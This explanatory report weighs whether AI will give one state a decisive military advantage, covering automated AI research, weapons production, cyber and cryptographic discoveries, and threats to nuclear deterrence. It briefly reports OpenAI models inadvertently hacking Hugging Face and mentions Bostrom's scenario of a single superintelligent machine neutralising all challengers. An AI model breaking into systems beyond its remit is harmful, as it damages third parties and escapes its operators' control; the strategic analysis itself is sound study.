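# Whether AI Will Be Decisive in Military Power and Great-Power Competition

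## What would it mean for AI to be decisive?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, rank targets, steer drones and probe computer networks, and the United States and China both want to lead in it. Analysts disagree about how much such a lead would matter. Some expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower every rival, while others expect AI to change war and work greatly without determining who wins wars or which state becomes the most powerful.

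Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' published statements and gave these camps names. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" believe that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, will gain a decisive strategic advantage: a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, but they do not expect it to yield a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. (A third camp expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence altogether, in which case it hardly matters who built it.)

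Politicians make looser claims about AI. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs" within a decade. These are different predictions, because the character of warfare can change completely for every state while the same states keep winning. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) defines the character of warfare as the dominant way to fight and win in a given period.

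### Battles, campaigns, wars and rivalries

*The Hierarchy of Combat* (Dupuy Institute, 2019) lists the six levels into which the American military historian Trevor Dupuy divided combat, from highest to lowest: war, campaign, battle, engagement, action and duel. Four levels are enough here. The lowest is a single fight lasting hours or days, called an "engagement" below, though Dupuy would call the bigger ones battles. The second is a campaign, a series of fights towards one military goal. The third is the political outcome of the war, meaning who gets what they fought for. The fourth is the balance between great powers over decades, which is not on Dupuy's list because it is not a form of combat.

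Tanks had their first mass success at Cambrai, in northern France, on 20 November 1917. The Commonwealth's war-graves commission, the CWGC (2017), counts around 476 tanks and 1,000 guns on the British side and an advance of some five miles, a distance not seen since the early stages of the war. Church bells rang in Britain, but ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and retook much of the ground. The Tank Museum's *The Legacy of Cambrai* puts the losses at 45,000 British and 41,000 German, and concludes that the battle did not change the wider strategic situation. Even the first day's success did not depend on tanks alone. Gunners aimed by calculation, without the usual ranging shots that gave an attack away, and infantry and aircraft worked to the same plan. That combination did not fully succeed until Amiens in August 1918, when commanders were willing to stop an attack before it stalled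 and had the resources to start another elsewhere.

Precision-guided bombs decided the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan, but not the war. After two months of US air attacks, the Taliban had lost their strongholds and were fleeing (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Enduring Freedom*). Drawing on 46 interviews with participants and an inspection of the terrain, Biddle (2002) concluded in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* that precision firepower was crucial, but within a "surprisingly orthodox" contest between two land armies. It worked because America's local allies had ground troops who could match their enemies, and Biddle warned that future allies might not. The bombs tipped a contest that was otherwise fairly even, which is what "other things being roughly equal" means in practice. The Taliban later learned to survive air strikes on their havens, writes the defence analyst John Arquilla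 in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, and in 2021 they retook Kabul from a government to which the United States had left substantial air power.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a weapon that ended a war, but historians dispute whether it did. The Japan Times' *Soviet checkmate finished Japan* (2005) dates the end of the consensus that it did to a 1995 article by Murray Sayle, who credited Japan's surrender to the Soviet attack in Manchuria on 9 August 1945. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa agrees, and thinks Japan would have surrendered soon after that attack even without the atomic bombs. His case rests partly on timing, because the Japanese government made its important decisions about surrender after the invasion, not in the three days between Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, as the Nuclear Museum explains. The evidence for the bomb includes the emperor's address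 to his people, which cited only the bomb, though a later message to the troops mentioned the invasion. Since historians still disagree about this case, we shouldn't expect a quick answer about whether AI decided a future war.

Even if the bomb did force Japan's surrender, as the older view holds, it did not decide the rivalry that followed. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes how little the United States gained from its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In May 1949 a committee set up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the Soviet Union could lose seventy cities to atomic bombs and still not be beaten. American planners expected a third world war to turn on campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Washington had hoped Stalin would be more pliable, but he became more stubborn for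 fear of looking weak. Holloway does credit the bomb with giving the Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe, and with making the Soviets more cautious.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives mundane examples of technologies that shifted power between states over the long run. The marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant shipping, let sailors find their longitude and helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine, the malaria drug, let European armies go further still. Quinine never won a battle, so a technology can decide little at the level of a single battle and still decide a lot over a century. But these tools shifted power away from peoples who lacked them, and settled much less between the European powers, which could all get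 them.

### Decisive, necessary and important

In what follows, a decisive technology is one sufficient to change who wins, at a stated level, other things being roughly equal. A necessary technology is one without which a state loses to a rival that has it. An important technology shifts the odds. Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Take two evenly matched states, A and B, and A's chance of beating B:

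| Who has the technology | A's chance if it is only important | A's chance if it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Only A | 60% | 95% |
| Only B | 40% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the technology is decisive when only one side has it. When both have it, neither gains an advantage, but neither can afford to give it up. If A did, its chance of winning would drop from 50 per cent to 5. A state can therefore be right to spend heavily on AI even if it gains no edge over its rival.

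The machine gun is a similar example. Horowitz notes that an army with machine guns could use them to attack an army without them. When both sides had them, along with barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War. Both sides needed machine guns, but the guns did not determine which side won.

The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) explains Biddle's distinction between "systemic" and "dyadic" theories of technology. Systemic theories concern how an invention changes combat in general, whoever owns it. In the Institute's summary, the machine gun moved the advantage to the defender and the tank moved it back to the attacker. Dyadic theories compare two particular states and give the edge to the one with the better equipment. "AI will transform war" is a systemic claim, and "AI will let America beat China" is a dyadic one.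 People often offer evidence for the first as if it proved the second.

The word "has" in the table also obscures differences in how well countries use a technology. Horowitz points out that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together to move and concentrate force quickly. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and thought of it mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies saw it as a floating airfield. A decisive gap can therefore open between two countries with the same technology, and it can close again once the slower one learns to use it well. People who expect slow adoption rely mainly on this argument. Those who foresee a decisive lead reply that AI differs from railways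 and carriers because it can speed up its own improvement, so the gap would keep growing.

### The kinds of military AI

"Military AI" covers several technologies that act at different levels. The most familiar in current wars is the decision-support system, software that gathers and ranks information or options for a human decision-maker. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed that they used a variety of AI tools to sift data. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that he claimed these tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that he gave an assurance that humans would always decide what to shoot. The Pentagon wants to go further. Hegseth's memo includes a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for everything from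 campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may look no different from an ordinary drone. The American MQ-9 Reaper has a remote pilot, and Horowitz observes that the difference between it and a self-flying version is software. Many of Ukraine's drones fall between the two. A human operator guides several drones towards the battle area and identifies the targets, and AI takes over for the final strike or when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Arquilla thinks this is transforming tactics, but he also thinks AI-aided bombing failed to bring victory over Iran, so his assessment of AI depends on the level of war.

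Cyber tools are harder to classify. AI can find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them faster and in greater numbers, but Lonergan (2025) writes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that it speeds up defenders too. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer may depend on whether a state patches its systems within hours or months.

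AI can also matter away from the battlefield, by speeding up research and production. This is mostly work for frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, from 2030, AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace, and submarines that navies are now building would still be within their planned service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption rather than a forecast, but the example shows why the grandest claims about AI and world power tend to rest on faster research and production. If factories can keep up, faster research changes which weapons exist, while better targeting helps an army win fights with the weapons it already has.

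### Nuclear weapons and electricity

People in this debate often compare AI to nuclear weapons or to electricity. Lonergan uses both comparisons when she calls AI "less like nuclear weapons than it is like electricity".

The bomb stands for a single weapon with a clear threshold. Once a state has it, that state can threaten enormous destruction without first reorganising its economy or its army. The bomb is also the hardest test for predictions of a decisive strategic advantage, because a nuclear-armed rival facing defeat could still inflict catastrophic damage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, claims that superintelligence would give an advantage that is decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

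Comparing AI to electricity treats it as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many activities and whose benefits come as organisations adapt to it. Pruet and colleagues note that early factories simply replaced their central source of mechanical power with electricity, and they suspect that users of AI may be at a similar stage. Horowitz made the comparison in 2018 about narrow AI, systems built for one task such as playing Go. Lonergan made it again in late 2025 about large language models, which are far more general.

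Comparing AI to nuclear weapons or electricity does not establish whether it will be decisive. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not settle the Cold War, whereas steamships, a highly general-purpose technology, helped a few states dominate much of the world. If AI is like electricity, we can infer something about how it would affect military power, and perhaps how quickly, but not that it will fail to be decisive.

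### Private owners of a public power

The comparison with the bomb fails on ownership, because governments built the first nuclear weapons while private companies build the leading AI models. Lonergan points out that those companies may not want what their governments want. If AI is a source of state power, this difference could lead to conflict, for example over how the military may use a model. Hegseth's memo calls for models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. On the structural account of such conflicts, a firm that controls something the state needs will end up in a fight with it, whoever is in charge. On the personality-based account, the conflicts result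 from the temperaments, politics and choices of particular leaders, and different people in the same jobs might have reached a deal. The main test case is the 2026 disputes between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

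## How could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book on superintelligence. He had a single machine in mind. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, he thought that a machine which reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with every potential challenger. Later writers put a state in the machine's place and filled in the steps between a clever program and world power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

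1. AI systems become able to do AI research without human help.
2. Companies run huge numbers of these systems, and progress in AI accelerates.
3. The state that gets there first pulls further ahead of its rivals.
4. It turns that lead into new weapons, faster economic growth or the ability to break into enemy networks.
5. Its rivals can't catch up or find a defence in time.

Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a chance of about 33 per cent. That is too low for a firm prediction, but a defence ministry would take very seriously a one-in-three chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

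### AI that does AI research

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that automating AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. AI algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. AI research is a good candidate for automation because people do it at a computer, without robots or laboratory benches. He estimated that by 2027 AI companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, whereas a leading lab in 2024 employed a few hundred.

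In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, imagine a smaller workforce of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

A tenfold speedup sounds modest when the workforce has grown about a millionfold. Aschenbrenner's estimate is this low because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding 100 million researchers wouldn't add any chips. He considers this the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury raised the same objection by asking why, if extra researchers speed things up so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. One plausible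 answer is that academics don't have the chips, which would support the objection.

Aschenbrenner replies that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that most projects could use three to ten times less computing power if people avoided silly bugs, got things right the first time and ran only the most informative tests. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. This makes a tenfold speed-up believable, but the argument rests on what lab staff think they could save, and nobody had tried it with millions of automated researchers.

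Partial automation would help much less. If AI did 70 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only about three times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90 per cent. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be especially hard to automate, but his best guess is a delay of only a couple of years.

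Diminishing returns to research could also slow progress. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run. If that gain takes a doubling of all the research done so far, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If it takes less, each gain arrives sooner than the last, which theorists call an intelligence explosion. If it takes more, each gain takes longer than the last and progress slows. Aschenbrenner thinks past trends favour the explosion. He adds that the enormous one-time increase in research effort from automation would probably carry progress a long way even if returns did diminish.

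Chip factories take years to build, but Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that software improvements could make AI dramatically more capable on the chips companies already own. It treats the design of better chips as a feedback loop separate from the software one. New chip designs still have to be manufactured, so the software loop matters most for anyone who expects an explosion in AI capabilities within months.

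### The evidence from 2026

In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month" and that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor autonomously. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and he gave this as a reason to slow down.

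He followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If AI made research ten times faster, 14 days would equal nearly five months of research at the old pace, and 90 days would equal about two and a half years. If AI only doubled the pace, 14 days would equal four weeks. A company would be unlikely to limit its use of its own models in research if they didn't help, although Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news, which could suggest a financial motive.

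Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think the early stages of the feedback loop are arguably visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. This is good evidence that AI now contributes to AI research, but it doesn't show how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI's work rather than from extra chips, money and staff. Tenfold is therefore a round number to reason with, though not an outlandish one. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

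### Does the leader keep pulling away?

Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe, as Amadori and colleagues summarize their view, that even a small lead when AI takes over AI research could become insurmountable. Amodei was more cautious in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), writing that there is "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds chips to the argument. A company with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the loop tightens as models do more of the research. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. (Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so it isn't a neutral judge.)

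The gap between two states keeps growing only while the leader progresses faster than the other. Suppose State A automates AI research and starts to progress ten times faster, and State B does the same six months later. In those six months, A makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace, while B makes half a year's worth, so A leads by four and a half years. Once B speeds up too, the gap stops growing, and B reaches each later milestone between five and six months after A does.

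So a tenfold speed-up creates a big gap but doesn't make it grow. The gap keeps growing only if A's pace keeps rising, from ten times to twenty to fifty, with B always a stage behind. Diminishing returns matter most here, because if progress gets harder as AI improves, A slows down first and B narrows the gap.

B can also steal the technology. Aschenbrenner argued in another chapter of *Situational Awareness* that poor security made it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American labs. If spies copied the automated researcher, China could immediately start its own intelligence explosion, and a six-month lead might disappear within hours. Chinese companies can also learn from American models without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation has helped Chinese labs stay close to American ones.

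The usual reply is that a state still needs chips to run a model it has stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has. A state that stole the best model but had a tenth as many chips as its rival could run only a tenth as many automated researchers. This reply holds as long as the chip gap lasts, but it means the advantage comes from hardware rather than from better AI.

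Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises a further objection, based on history: technology normally grows continuously across many projects, trade and theft spread it, and weaker powers form coalitions against the leader. In the AI Impacts copy of the essay, he concedes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, but adds that there were always at least a few and they kept one another in check. Kokotajlo still thinks a gradual acceleration could produce a decisive lead. In the example of A and B, six months is worth nearly ten times as much progress after AI speeds up research as it was before, without any sudden jump.

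### From a lead in research to a weapon in service

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. He also asks why people pay less attention to manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances when they discuss AI. His complaint is fair, because armies depend on manufactured equipment.

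Suppose that A, after five years' worth of progress, designs a weapon that could beat B. It then needs three years to build the factories, make the weapon and test it. B does exactly the same, a little later:

| Milestone | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Research starts to run ten times faster | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Design is ready, after five years' worth of progress | Month 6 | Month 11 |
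| Weapon enters service, three years later | Month 42 | Month 47 |

B catches up with A's design two and a half years before A has a usable weapon. It can use that time to develop a countermeasure, carry out sabotage, or build faster. If B needs only 30 months to get from design to service, it fields the weapon in month 41, slightly before A. This possibility matters for the contest with China. Amodei warned that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and that its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead.

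If B builds no faster than A, then A has the weapon to itself for about five months. That may be enough to win a war if the weapon works at once and A is willing to attack. But A's researchers will have made another thirty years' worth of progress while A was building the factories, so the weapon will be far behind their latest designs. A would have to keep deciding whether to build its current design or wait for a better one.

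The best reply is that AI could speed up building as well. If it cut three years of building to under four months, A would have its weapon in month 10, before B had finished the design. The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on fast production nearly as much as on fast research. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, and that armed forces and companies must then learn to use the results. An essay in Small Wars Journal replies that people raised bottleneck objections to *Situational Awareness* when it first came out, and that its timeline has since proved remarkably accurate. But that timeline was for AI, and an accurate forecast of AI progress doesn't show how fast factories can be built. The essay also relies on what American industry could produce "once geared for war", although gearing up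 is the slow part of the process.

New software for existing weapons avoids most of the delay. Anthropic claims that a regime with a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone coordination could field it in "weeks, not years". That seems plausible for a military that already owns the drones and knows how to update them. In the example, A would then have a software lead of four and a half years, while both sides still had the same machines.

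### New weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". They distinguish two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps through next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, which is much harder because the victim could retaliate, or attack before the weapon was ready.

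In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had smart munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

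His numbers are reasonably consistent. At ten times the old pace, every year of head start puts A nine years further ahead, so a lead of 20 to 30 years requires a head start of about 2.2 to 3.3 years. A six-month head start would give a lead of only 4.5 years. The coalition also had weapons already built and crews already trained, which Iraq could not copy within a few days.

Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if an intelligence explosion is fast enough for those months to separate roughly human-level AI from something far better. In that case, he relies on weapons that need little industry: hacking, limited drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered diseases. A state with a shorter lead has time to build less, so the "mere months" version of the argument needs different evidence from the industrial version.

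### Economic growth that rivals can't match

A state could also gain a decisive advantage by becoming much richer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so a country that wants more workers could buy chips instead of waiting for its population to grow. Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots can do physical work, economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

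Suppose states A and B have economies of equal size, both growing at 5 per cent a year, and AI raises A's growth to 30 per cent. If B's growth stays at 5 per cent, A's economy will be more than eight times as large as B's after ten years, and B probably could not compete militarily after that. But if B also reaches 30 per cent growth six months after A, A's economy will be only about 11 per cent larger. With a two-year delay, it will be about 53 per cent larger. Either lead would be useful, but countries with larger economic leads have lost wars.

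A short head start does little by itself, so the advantage in this case depends on whether the rival can follow at all. This is why Amodei cares so much about export controls on chips. He argues that powerful AI needs millions of chips and that only well-enforced controls can stop China from getting them. If he is right about chips, a state could shut its rival out of fast growth for years, but the advantage shrinks to about 11 per cent if the rival can make or buy enough of them.

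The need to physically build power plants, mines and factories also limits growth. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to be good at building them. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

### Cyber operations

A short lead in AI looks most dangerous in cyberattacks because they need no new factories, and the evidence there is also the most recent. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Another worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

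That had changed by December 5, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

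Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Tsai (2026) collects the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the older methods behind much of today's secure communication. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

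This is impressive evidence of AI's capability, because the weaknesses had always been there, in some of the mathematics that people most want to break, and AI helped find them within months. The military effect is much less clear. A weakness can make a code far easier to break and still leave it impractical to break, and outsiders can't judge how close these weaknesses are to a usable attack while the methods stay secret. If one became usable, a state that kept it secret could read a rival's messages, including old ones. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. That could be a huge intelligence advantage, but the state would still need an army that could act on what it learned.

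A state that uses AI to find a weakness may not keep it secret for long, because others are probably using AI to look for it too. Two competing companies got results of this kind at around the same time, and they warned that American labs "are not the only research labs".

AI has also sped up the search for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic says that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. These defenders had better AI than the attackers and could send repairs to their users quickly. Flaws in power grids and water systems are harder to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that operators may leave them in place for years or decades, because the equipment must run without interruption or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

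The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models also broke into live systems in July, when they inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

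Aschenbrenner envisions hacking that could "shut down" the armed forces of any state without superintelligence, which goes far beyond getting into one company's network. An attacker would have to break into many separate military networks, stay hidden in them and disable them all at about the same time. State A might have enough time to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before almost anyone else, and they still need until some point in the first half of 2027 to finish protecting themselves. A similar delay in State B could last longer than A's five-month lead. But B's engineers would start repairs as soon as its networks failed, so A would need conventional forces in position to take something that B couldn't win back once the networks recovered.

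## Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Suppose State A wins the AI race and gets better drones, a bigger economy and access to State B's networks. If enough of B's nuclear weapons survive an attack, B can still retaliate by destroying A's cities. This ability, called second-strike capability, is the hardest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage because B can use it without winning any battles.

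In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Without nuclear weapons it would need a powerful ally to be safe from either country, but with them it can deter an invasion by itself. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote a Foreign Affairs article on AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea but still little power to coerce it. An eightfold lead from AI-driven growth would be far smaller than that advantage.

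Nuclear weapons don't protect a state from all pressure. Fearon compares conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A might therefore win a dispute over a remote border territory, but it would struggle to take B's capital.

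To escape this limit, A would have to destroy B's weapons, intercept them in flight or stop the order to fire. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, though they accept that extremely fast AI progress could change this. Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks the defences against these methods have held because overcoming them costs too much, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

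### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies have to listen, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Missile submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint clues from sonar, disturbances that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and wakes that satellite radar may pick up on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would detect submarines only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow them.

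This would be hard for the drones to do. Winter-Levy points out that most have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances, and that some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. B could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines close to home. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested hiding them in lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so A would have to find them all.

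The Cold War offers some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. A deterrent can therefore remain more vulnerable for years. But the US Navy never got close to finding every submarine at once, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through. An attacker also wouldn't need a truck's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the truck might be. Suppose a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the attacker's information is 30 minutes old when its warhead arrives. The truck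 could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would shrink the circle to about 140 square kilometres.

B benefits from the same geometry, because a truck that drives twice as fast has four times as much area to hide in. B can also build dummy trucks, hang netting over roads and park in tunnels. None of this requires advanced AI, so B could protect its launchers without catching up with A in AI. AI may also help B more than A. Lonergan cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues AI could make military deception more effective. Geist also thinks some of the data-combining problems are beyond any computer, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

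### Intercepting missiles

A missile shield would let A miss a few of B's weapons and still be safe. But land-based missiles fly between the United States and Russia or China in about 30 minutes, at about 20 times the speed of sound, and they can release decoys. AI could predict their paths, help tell decoys from warheads and design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like partly from B's missile tests, which B could stage to mislead it. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

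Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so B can always afford to overwhelm A's shield. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, A could afford to keep up. That would be a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile.

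Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where the direct cost of what they sell makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale's partial answer is that components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. AI could therefore make production much cheaper too, but for costs to fall tenfold, this would have to be true of most of what goes into an interceptor.

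Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks American missile defences are part of the reason. He also asks why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear bombs into a country that fails to keep out drugs.

### Disabling command networks

A could try to stop B from ordering the use of its nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts, but some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and knowing where they are doesn't help much because even a direct nuclear hit may not destroy them.

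Cyberattack is the more plausible route, and the one Winter-Levy is least sure about. A would probably have to be inside B's networks well in advance, and if B discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to start. A also couldn't rehearse on the real network. As a defence, Fearon suggests cutting nuclear systems off from other networks and combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found make encryption look less dependable, but they don't affect random codes that each side uses only once.

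Some states have also planned for losing all contact with their leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership appeared to be gone.

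### Why 99 per cent isn't enough

Suppose B has 100 launchers, and A has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, A's chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so A would probably face retaliation.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none of the 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
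| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

B could also build more launchers. With 200 of them, A's chance of success would fall from 37 per cent to 13 per cent. A missile shield would help A, but only to a degree. If B still launched three missiles and A had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, A would stop all three only 73 per cent of the time.

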